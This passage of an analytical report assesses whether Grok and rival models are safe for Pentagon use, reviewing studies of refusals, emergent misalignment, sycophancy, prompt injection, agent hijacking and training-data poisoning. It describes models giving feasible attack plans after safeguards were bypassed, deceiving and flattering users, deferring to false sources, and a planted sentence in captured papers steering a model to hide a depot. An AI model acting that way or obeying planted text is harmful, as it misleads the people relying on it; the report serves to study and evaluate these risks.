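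The study doesn't show how any of these models would perform for the US military. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy in a deployed weapon, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American workflows, and its main worry was misuse by non-state armed groups. According to EconoTimes, it also considered general-purpose models too slow for live targeting, though they could label footage to train other systems. The government's versions may behave differently from those tested. Most of the figures in the press concern Anthropic and OpenAI, so they are little help in judging how Grok compares.

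These results bear on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ моделі можна обманом змусити ідентифікувати цивільних осіб як військові цілі*, writes that Anthropic's models did worst in these scenarios, though none did especially well. This supports Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable to choose targets alone. It also weakens any suggestion that Claude's safety training would have made it the safer choice for the targeting work Anthropic did allow.

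### Feasible attack plans from all four developers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each of the four produced feasible plans for an attack in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two gave information for attacking the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but the models assembled it in hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months.

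xAI's service, like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had some safeguards against this kind of misuse. The four services' safeguards included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques. Some of these safeguards belong to the public service rather than to the model, so a government version might lack them.

The test can't rank the developers. GAO assigned each service at random to one of the two scenarios and to a letter from A to D, and its summary doesn't match the letters to the names, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out. Even with the names, the results would only show that each service eventually failed in one scenario, not whether it complied on the third attempt or after a full day's work.

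To rank the models, testers would have to measure how much effort it takes to get past each one's refusals. The research group FAR.AI attempts such a comparison of developers' safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point wrote that nobody appeared to have plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack. Until somebody does, buyers have to rely on occasional tests that cover different models and use different questions.

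### What developers publish about their safety work

Developers also describe their own safety work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, including xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In these policies, developers state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Typical examples are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and automated AI research.

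Marking a school as a target falls under none of these headings. The companies' promises about war have the same gap. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that these "red lines" set a very low bar, because they concern extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons and draw attention away from the decision-support tools the companies are already helping to build. A developer could therefore follow its policy fully and still release a model that performs badly in Maven.

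The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is one of the outside groups that grade developers on what they publish and do. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller safety frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute praised Anthropic for its comparatively detailed framework, its solid tests of whether its models scheme against their users, and its industry-leading transparency. It also advised the company to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its framework.

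Anthropic's good marks are consistent with how Claude treated would-be attackers in the chatbot test, but not with how Claude Opus 5.5 handled the pictures of Minab. The institute and Vals AI assessed different things, so neither result discredits the other. A company can be open about its methods, test carefully for the dangers it has listed, and still miss one it hasn't listed. Openness is still useful to a military buyer. Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts and the specifications for their behavior, so a tester can check a model's answers against what the company intended.

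The published tests show that developers' models differ greatly in what they refuse, which is half of the critics' first premise. They don't establish the other half, that xAI's models are the most permissive, because Grok was in the middle of EdgeRunner's range in most settings, was absent from the chatbot test, and has no identifiable result in GAO's test. That claim rests mainly on Grok's scandals and on unpublished government reviews.

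## Whether a model that refuses less also fails in other ways

Grok's critics see unsafe compliance as a sign of a broader problem. They expect a model that complies too easily to also flatter officers, guess at facts and give in when users push back. The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" makes sense only if a developer can remove refusals without changing much else about the model. Three hypotheses could explain how refusals relate to a model's other faults, and each has different consequences for a military buyer.

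Under the separate-habit hypothesis, refusing is one learned behaviour among many. If this is true, a model will score the same on everything else after a developer removes its refusals, and its refusal rate is not evidence about its honesty or judgement.

According to the spillover hypothesis, training that removes refusals also changes a model's other behaviour, because the same weights produce both. If this is right, the model will become less truthful or easier to sway no matter who retrains it, so a version of Claude or ChatGPT retrained for the Pentagon would also be at risk.

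According to the neglect hypothesis, a low refusal rate does no damage itself but suggests that the developer also skimped on other safety work. The hypothesis predicts that the models that refuse least will do worst on other tests, although a careful developer could reduce refusals without harm. It also implies that making Grok refuse more would not fix its other faults.

Researchers can test for spillover by comparing one model before and after a change, and for neglect by comparing models from different developers. More than one hypothesis may be partly true.

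### Removing refusals from a military model

FitzGerald and colleagues edited the weights of EdgeRunner 20B, their company's military model, to suppress its refusals. They made versions with lighter and heavier edits and gave each one the veterans' questions, as well as ten tests of military knowledge and seven public tests of general ability. TruthfulQA, one of the public tests, measures whether a model endorses common misconceptions. The losses in the table are relative to the original model's scores, so a 2% loss would lower a score of 50 to 49.

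| Veterans' questions answered | Military tests (average) | General tests (average) | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – | – |
| 50.2% | −1.1% | −1.5% | −10.7% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% | −13.9% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |

The model lost little of its military knowledge up to an answer rate of about 70%, but beyond that the losses grew steeply and varied by subject. At an answer rate of 93.1%, its score fell by 24.0% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by only 4.0% on cyber operations. The heaviest edit did worse on both measures, with an answer rate of 82.7% and an average drop of 34.2% in military scores. FitzGerald and colleagues examined the questions that only the edited versions got wrong and found that the reasoning was the same length but wrong more often.

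The misconceptions test is the strongest sign of spillover. At an answer rate of 69.5%, the model's score on this test had fallen by 13.0%, while none of its scores on the other six general tests had fallen by more than 3.4%. Perhaps this is because the right answer on such a test often rejects a popular claim, and a model that has become less likely to refuse requests is also more likely to endorse the claim. An edited version of Google's Gemma 3 12B shows a similar loss. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, and its misconceptions score fell by 17.1%. However, its score on a test of very hard science questions fell even more, by 27.8%, so the damage was not specific to truthfulness.

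These results are evidence against the pure form of the separate-habit hypothesis, at least for this way of removing refusals. Editing finished weights is a blunt method, and FitzGerald and colleagues call it a stopgap. They would rather train a military model without any examples of refusal. They expect this to avoid the losses but have not yet shown that it does. They also didn't test whether the edited versions flattered users more or helped with unlawful requests.

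### Bad training that spreads

A developer that wanted fewer refusals would more likely train the model further than edit its weights directly. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), researchers have found since 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Developers can't easily screen out such examples, because filters for toxic text don't flag them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an estimate that training on harmless examples raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one common type of model.

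*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to stop refusing harmless requests can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones. A vendor that retrained a model to explain truck bombs would therefore need to check whether the model had also become willing to plan a reprisal against a village. The effect doesn't always occur, since EdgeRunner's training on military subjects left its model's refusals unchanged.

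Emergent misalignment is a much wider change, in which training on bad examples in one subject makes a model behave badly in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

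It did so only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the best-known rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the model's behaviour on them was interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects can cause emergent misalignment, just as training on insecure code can. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

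They also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, which makes their work unusually relevant to Grok. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of its training data and rewarded it for answering every question. It scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. This is the best evidence for the separate-habit hypothesis, because the model still behaved normally on most of the questions.

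The versions with and without safety training reacted about equally badly when the team trained them on wrong advice. But when the team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and from a version of it without safety training, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. Safety training may therefore protect a model from mistakes in later rewards, which matters because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

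### How far the finding holds

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the task well before they became misaligned. In 71% of the cases of misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

They warn that if a defence ministry trains a model to refuse less, the model could also deceive its users and sabotage systems. Their experiments don't test this, because the training data was insecure code and bad medical advice, whereas a ministry would presumably use correct answers to lawful questions. The warning would apply if the ministry's examples were careless or wrong.

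In one mid-sized model, the effect also depended on superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the model in turn on risky and safe financial advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones. The model handled harmful questions much as before but gave harmful answers to harmless ones, so a test that counted refusals would have missed the damage.

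Repairing a misaligned model may also work less well than it seems to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the misalignment, as measured by standard questions, with about 200 good examples. But Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples can hide misalignment instead of removing it. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt told the model to format its answers like computer code. Some of this hidden misalignment remained after 10,000 good examples.

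A military tester should therefore use prompts like the ones the model will get in use. In Maven, these may contain forms, coordinates and sensor data instead of conversational questions. A model could pass a general safety test and still behave differently in Maven if the format of the prompts resembled bad examples from its training.

### Faults that a refusal count misses

The broadest follow-up measured refusals and other faults side by side. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen sets of data known to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate afterwards, they report

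$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. A model that gave deceptive answers half the time before training and 80% of the time afterwards would score 0.6.

Refusal rates changed little after training, ranging from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8 when averaged over the thirteen datasets. Other faults grew much more. Ministral-3-14B had the largest fall in refusals and scored 0.73 for hallucination, 0.64 for deception and 0.44 for sycophancy. Lost ability may explain some of this, since the model also did 6.7 points worse on general tests. Gemma-3-4B refused more often after training but still scored 0.58 for deception.

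The two newest models did best. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, although the training method may have reached less of that model. Gemma-4-31B changed little except in deception, where it scored 0.43. Newer models may resist this kind of damage better, but a buyer can't assume they are immune.

Well-meant training can make a model less accurate without much change in how often it refuses harmful requests. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). The rate of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warmer models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Training two of the models to sound cold caused no comparable rise in errors, so the warmth seems to be responsible.

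All this weakens the case for using refusals as a general measure of safety. A model that refuses reliably may still lie, guess or flatter. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, trained models on flattering answers while trying to limit how much flattery the models learned. In the largest model, their method cut sycophancy by 62.0% compared with ordinary training but raised refusals of plainly worded harmful requests by only 2.1%, and in the smallest model refusals fell. The link between flattery and refusal may be stronger when the user pressures the model.

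The researchers then added to each harmful request a sentence urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattering answers had substantially weakened refusals under this pressure, and in the largest model their method recovered about 95% of the loss. When an officer repeats an order after the model has objected, the situation is closer to this test than to a single plain request. A refusal test without pressure could therefore make a sycophantic model look safer than it would be in a command post.

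### Grok in July 2025

The July 2025 Grok episode shows that changing a model's instructions can also have wider effects on its behaviour, without any new training. On 8 July, a few days after Musk said an update had significantly improved Grok, the chatbot began posting antisemitic replies on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The replies included a suggestion that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, and xAI apologised at the end of the week.

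xAI's statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprints, gives more detail about the upstream update that the company blamed. The update was active for 16 hours, and outdated code in it made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading on X, including extremist ones. xAI removed the code, reorganised the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

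The outdated code included instructions for Grok to reply like a human, speak bluntly and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as ARY News reports in *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to voice unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user. The Decoder adds that Grok mirrored the tone of the posts around it. The replacement instructions were to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that the media and posts on X are biased.

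The quoted lines call for a blunt manner, not antisemitism. According to xAI, Grok copied the extremist content from other people's posts. That is a form of spillover, though it came from instructions rather than training. Giving the same instructions and posts to other developers' models would show whether Grok was unusually prone to this failure.

Milder side effects of instructions are well documented. When Ibrahim and colleagues told two models to be warm, without retraining them, errors on prompts containing a false belief rose by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in the other. An operator of a military system could cause a similar problem with an instruction such as "answer every question directly and do not lecture the user", which might reduce refusals but also suppress a warning that the imagery is old.

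### Failures that matter to a commander

Even a model that never carried out a forbidden request could mislead a commander by stating a guess as a fact, dropping a correct objection because a superior disagreed, or failing to mention that it lacked data. Models from different developers have been compared on all three failures, but the comparisons vary in quality and only some include Grok.

The evidence is weakest for false confidence. Frontier models differed widely in how often they made things up on the short-question benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, but the results don't show whether models that refuse less make things up more. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an older test in which Meta's Llama-3.1-405B made the fewest errors on one set of factual questions, counting only those it tried to answer, but wrongly declined 56.77% of the questions that had answers.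 So training a model to decline less could make it guess more, if the training doesn't distinguish between questions the model shouldn't answer and questions it doesn't know the answer to.

How a model handles missing data is easier to test, because researchers can leave out something it needs. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models filled in missing facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. It also cites a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they could not know the answer. In EdgeRunner's test, by contrast, Grok refused far more often when it reasoned first. Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety may therefore be different behaviors.

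Current models did better on satellite images, the kind of material that Maven handles. *EarthRecord* (2026) included 12 questions that could not be answered from the available evidence, and ran each three times. Ten models responded that the evidence was insufficient in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 36, but it also declined 38.8% of the questions that involved recognising something in an image, mostly without looking at one. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35 and declined only 4.2% of the recognition questions. Yet it also marked the school in Minab as a target in most trials, so a model that notices missing evidence can still misread the evidence it has.

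How often a model declines to answer is a poor guide to whether it declines at the right times. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. When the correct option was present, the rate at which models declined to choose ranged from 0% to 63.0%. Removing it raised those rates by only about 5 percentage points on average. The Claude models declined far more often than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost always picked an option, but only Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra showed a statistically clear response to the missing answer.

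The best comparisons that include Grok test whether models agree with someone who is wrong. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. The note led seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, to change between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. A user who claimed to be an expert influenced most of the models less than the supposed source did.

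A military model might defer in the same way to an intelligence report marked "confirmed". Experiments on the internals of three open models suggest that deference to sources and agreement with users are partly separate, so training a model to stand up to an officer may not teach it to doubt a false report. An enemy could exploit this, but an analyst's honest mistake would be enough to cause an error.

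In tests with images, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in to misleading pressure at average rates of 40% to 52%, depending on the measure, compared with 11% to 37% for Grok 4.2 and 17% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash. Grok's lowest figures are less reliable because some of its answers were missing. Its rate was 74% on one set of images, but it was not consistently the worst of the models.

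*FIGS* (2026) tested models for sycophancy over several turns of conversation. Its measure closest to a dispute with a superior was how often a model broke the rule against giving in to pressure. Grok 4.6 did so in 54 of 390 conversations, the fewest of any model tested, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 178, the most. GPT-5.6-Sol also had 50 severe sycophancy failures, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 12. These results count somewhat against the neglect hypothesis, at least as an account of xAI. OpenAI's models refused nearly all the military questions in EdgeRunner's test, yet one of its later models gave in to pressure far more often than Grok. The users in *FIGS* were not officers, and xAI may have improved Grok since the versions that alarmed government reviewers. Still, the test did not find a link between readiness to answer and giving in to pressure, so it does not support a buyer's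 inference that Grok would defer to a mistaken colonel because it answers readily.

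## Whether weak safety training makes a model easier to manipulate

Only training teaches a model to treat instructions from an authorized user differently from text planted by an enemy. A colonel is entitled to instruct his unit's software even when he is mistaken, while an enemy who gets text into it has no such authority. Grok's critics expect a model with weak safety training to fail to make this distinction. Hijacking tests of DeepSeek's models support them, but Grok's results vary widely between versions, and a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how easily an outsider can manipulate it.

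### Learning whose instructions count

A chat model processes the system prompt, the user's request and any attached document as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but these are tokens too, so the developer has to train the model with examples to obey one part and merely read another.

OpenAI researchers described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). Take a system prompt $s$, a user's request $u$ and a harmless document $d$, and let the model write an answer $y$. Then insert an instruction into the document, which turns it into $d'$, and train the model to give the same answer as before by lowering

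$$-\log \pi(y \mid s, u, d').$$

Over many such examples, the model learns to answer as if nobody had inserted the instruction. Researchers at Meta instead trained a model called SecAlign on pairs of answers, in which the answer that does the user's task is rated above the one that obeys the inserted instruction.

The model can't just ignore every command in a document, because an officer may attach a checklist and ask the model to follow it. The steps on the checklist then carry the officer's authority. The model has to learn from examples which commands carry that authority, so it can make mistakes when the wording is new.

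In the examples used for this part of safety training, the right answer is usually to finish the user's task, so the training doesn't make a model more reluctant to help its user. A developer can therefore neglect this part and still teach the model to refuse often.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that this version follows system prompts better and, as a side effect, cooperates more with misuse when the system prompt encourages it. It cooperated in 32% of such test scenarios, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. In a military system, the department or a contractor writes the system prompt, so the risk comes from a careless or malicious insider.

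### A planted sentence in a captured document

Suppose troops capture a box of papers from an enemy supply unit, and an analyst asks a model to list every fuel depot the papers mention. The enemy expected to lose the box, so a clerk added a sentence among the delivery figures asking any software that reads the papers to leave the northern depot off the list.

A scanner turns the page into text, and the analyst's software places that text below the request. Both the request and the planted sentence then affect each token the model writes in the list. A model that has learned to rank instructions lists the northern depot. Ideally it also mentions the planted sentence, which is useful intelligence because it shows what the enemy wants to hide. A model that hasn't learned this may leave the depot out of a list that still looks complete, and the analyst would have to reread the papers to find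 the gap.

This example is a prompt injection attack. A test that counts refusals would miss the weakness because nobody in the example makes a dangerous request. The model's job requires it to read the papers, so refusing to read them would also be a failure.

Data poisoning doesn't require giving the model an instruction. A year earlier, the enemy could have posted web pages that falsely say the symbol on its fuel tanks means drinking water. If a developer pretrains a model on those pages, the model may later describe the northern depot as a water store. The enemy might also get the false pages into a library of reports that the model searches before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. False reports in the library are easier to fix, because an engineer who finds one can delete it. A false association in the weights is hard to find and may take further training to remove.

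### Comparing models under attack

Agent hijacking is prompt injection that makes an agent take a harmful action. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested for it in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with Claude Opus 4 and three OpenAI models. The agents worked in a simulated environment containing instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running the American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login credentials.

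The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Another DeepSeek model had answered the most questions in EdgeRunner's test. DeepSeek therefore fits the critics' description of a developer whose models refuse little and are easy to manipulate. But CAISI didn't test Grok or Gemini, and a White House plan had told it to evaluate Chinese models. The 12-to-1 ratio also doesn't show how common hijacking is, since the rates could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. In a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST estimated that the leading Chinese models were about eight months behind the American ones in capability, but that estimate doesn't show whether the gap in hijacking has narrowed.

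The broadest comparison comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models acting as agents that used tools, edited code or operated a computer. In one scenario, an assistant checks an inbox for urgent messages, and a planted email tries to make it mark a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed it.

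Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They hijacked the Gemini model in all 37 scored scenarios and the Claude model in 13. The attackers could choose which models to attack and how hard to try, so the researchers also ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, except for some attacks that a few models couldn't process. These attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Claude models were the most resistant, followed by Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT models.

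Grok 4 was one of the harder models to hijack, which is evidence against the claim that xAI neglects all of its safety training. Anthropic proposed the contest, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. However, the organisers hid the models' names from the attackers, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking. The contest tested the models without runtime filters and mostly without reasoning, so the products customers use may do better or worse.

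A model's general ability doesn't explain well how easily it can be hijacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of hard science questions, but attackers hijacked Gemini almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to each developer's training recipe. Developers can apparently improve a lot in one generation, since 16% of the collected attacks worked on Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a model against injection doesn't guarantee that it will be robust. SecAlign had such training, but it was among the open-weight models, which were generally easier to hijack. Attackers began to succeed against it more quickly after several thousand attempts, perhaps because they had found a method that worked.

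### What developers publish about injection

xAI has used a public test called AgentDojo. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes how malicious tools and users try to divert the model from its assigned task towards something harmful, such as sending an email or leaking private data. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a success rate of 5% for these attacks when the model reasons first and 1% when it doesn't. Five months later, the rate for Grok 4.20 was 33%.

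In chat, Grok refused harmful requests more reliably over the same period. On xAI's own set of such requests, Grok 4.1 with reasoning answered 7%, while Grok 4.20 answered almost none. But as an agent, Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of malicious tasks such as fraud, compared with 14% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. A buyer who looked only at the chat results would have missed the increases in both hijacking and compliance with malicious tasks. xAI doesn't explain the rise in hijacking. A model trained to follow instructions more closely may also follow planted ones more closely, or xAI may have changed how it ran the test.

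The public can't tell whether xAI has since fixed the problem. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests and 0.04% of a standard set of jailbreaks (attempts by a user to talk the model out of refusing), but it gives no result for prompt injection.

As of mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic had published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, from known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Testing with known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. NIST advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, because a new system may block the old ones and still have other weaknesses.

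The number of attempts matters as well. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards it was still 57.1%. If every attempt had the same independent chance $q$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

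$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give about a 79% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and 200 attempts would make success nearly certain. It actually took 200 attempts to reach about 79%, so the attempts were not independent, and some tasks seem to be much harder to attack than others. An enemy who can plant many documents gets many attempts, but the extra attempts help less than independent ones would.

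### Do models that refuse more resist better?

If models that refused more requests were also harder to manipulate, a military buyer could use either trait to predict the other. The table compares each developer's results on EdgeRunner's questions from veterans with its results on the hijacking test. The two tests often used different versions of a developer's models.

| Developer | Veterans' questions answered | Hijacking result |
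|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 66.7% | 12 times the American rate in CAISI's test |
| xAI | 42.1% (Grok 4) | Grok 4 close to the GPT models, behind Claude |
| Anthropic | 39.2% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 2.5% of collected attacks worked |
| Google | 38.0–48.4% | 45% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 16% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| OpenAI | 1.5–12.5% | Close to Grok 4, behind Claude |
| Amazon | 1.8–5.0% | 51% (Nova 1 Premier) |

Only DeepSeek clearly fits the neglect hypothesis, which predicts that the models that refuse least will also do worst on other safety tests. Amazon's models refused nearly all of the soldiers' questions, yet about half of the collected attacks worked on one of these models. Grok 4 and the Claude model answered about 40% of the questions and resisted most attacks.

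Newer Claude models show no fixed link between refusing harmful requests and resisting prompt injection either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it resisted injection better, according to a review of its system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Sonnet 5 improved at both resisting injection and refusing malicious coding requests, but it also wrongly refused legitimate coding requests more often. A developer can therefore train the two together or separately, so a buyer has to test both.

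### Poisoning a model with a few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few false pages can do harm even among the vast amount of text used to pretrain a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a rare trigger phrase came before gibberish. They tested whether the models would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

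About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, these documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. The number of documents an attacker needs may therefore stay roughly the same as models grow, and a hostile government could easily publish a few hundred web pages.

However, gibberish is easy to notice, and a subtle falsehood about depots may be harder to plant. The models were also much smaller than those the Pentagon uses. Later safety training could weaken a planted trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check that it is gone. The best protection is careful selection of the training data, which is separate from safety training, so a model could be excellent at ranking instructions and still have learned a planted falsehood.

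### Was Grok easier to poison?

Unnamed reviewers reportedly found Grok easier to poison than other models, but they may not have simulated a deliberate attack. The Wall Street Journal uses "data poisoning" broadly, for manipulated, biased or inaccurate data that corrupts the underlying data sets. The Journal's sources also said the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok under President Biden, partly because the origins of its training data were hard to trace and xAI had done too little red teaming.

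Poor records of training data make poisoning harder to rule out but don't show that it happened. xAI describes Grok 4.6's training data only broadly, as public data, data it generated itself and data it had the rights to use. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker have made a similar complaint about commercial models in general, so it isn't clear that xAI's records are worse than its rivals'.

To compare how easily planted training documents affect different models, testers would have to add the same documents to each developer's training data and train the models again. Government reviewers almost certainly couldn't do that. They more likely tested what happens when Grok draws on a library that contains false reports, and outsiders could repeat such a test. They would give each model the same questions, the same library and the same search software, then replace a few true reports with false ones and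 measure

$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{false reports}) - P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{clean library}).$$

A clearly larger $\Delta$ for the government version of Grok than for the others would support the claim, especially if true reports in the same library contradicted the false ones. The closest public evidence doesn't show that Grok is easier to manipulate than other models. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, a note from a supposedly verified source swayed most of the models, including Grok and GPT-5.4.

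The claim is specific enough to take seriously, but nobody has published the figures needed to confirm it. In her March letter, Warren asked the Pentagon what safeguards protected Grok from data poisoning.

### What a closed network keeps out

The Pentagon's defenders can argue that classified networks are closed, so an outsider can't email an agent there or show it a web page, and a hijacked agent would have difficulty sending secrets to a foreign server. A closed network would also block the kind of live social media posts that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic answers in July 2025. GenAI.mil doesn't have the same protection because it handles unclassified work.

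Attackers also get no feedback from a closed system. In Gray Swan's contest, contestants saw the conversation before writing their attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could try again after a failure. An enemy clerk who plants a sentence in a box of papers has none of these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

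A closed network doesn't keep out text planted by an enemy, because intelligence services deliberately collect intercepted messages, captured papers and foreign websites, and an analyst may give any of these to a model. The network doesn't protect the model's original training either, which takes place outside it and draws on public data, and each new version brings in more of that data. An enemy can also reach the model through insiders, contractors and allies who share reports.

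An enemy can also practise on the public versions of Grok and ChatGPT, and an attack that works on them may work on a government version with the same weights. An attack may even carry over from another developer's model. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Good training still helps, since none of the attacks collected from the easily hijacked Qwen model worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

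Secrecy can slow repairs as well. If xAI can't see the traffic on a classified network, it will learn of a new attack there only when someone notices it and is allowed to report it.

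## How models choose targets and escalate in simulated wars

A model can recommend an unlawful strike even if nobody has hijacked it. Researchers test for this by giving models simulated battles and crises and recording what they choose to attack and how far they escalate. Grok's critics would expect poor results in these tests from a model that seldom refuses requests.

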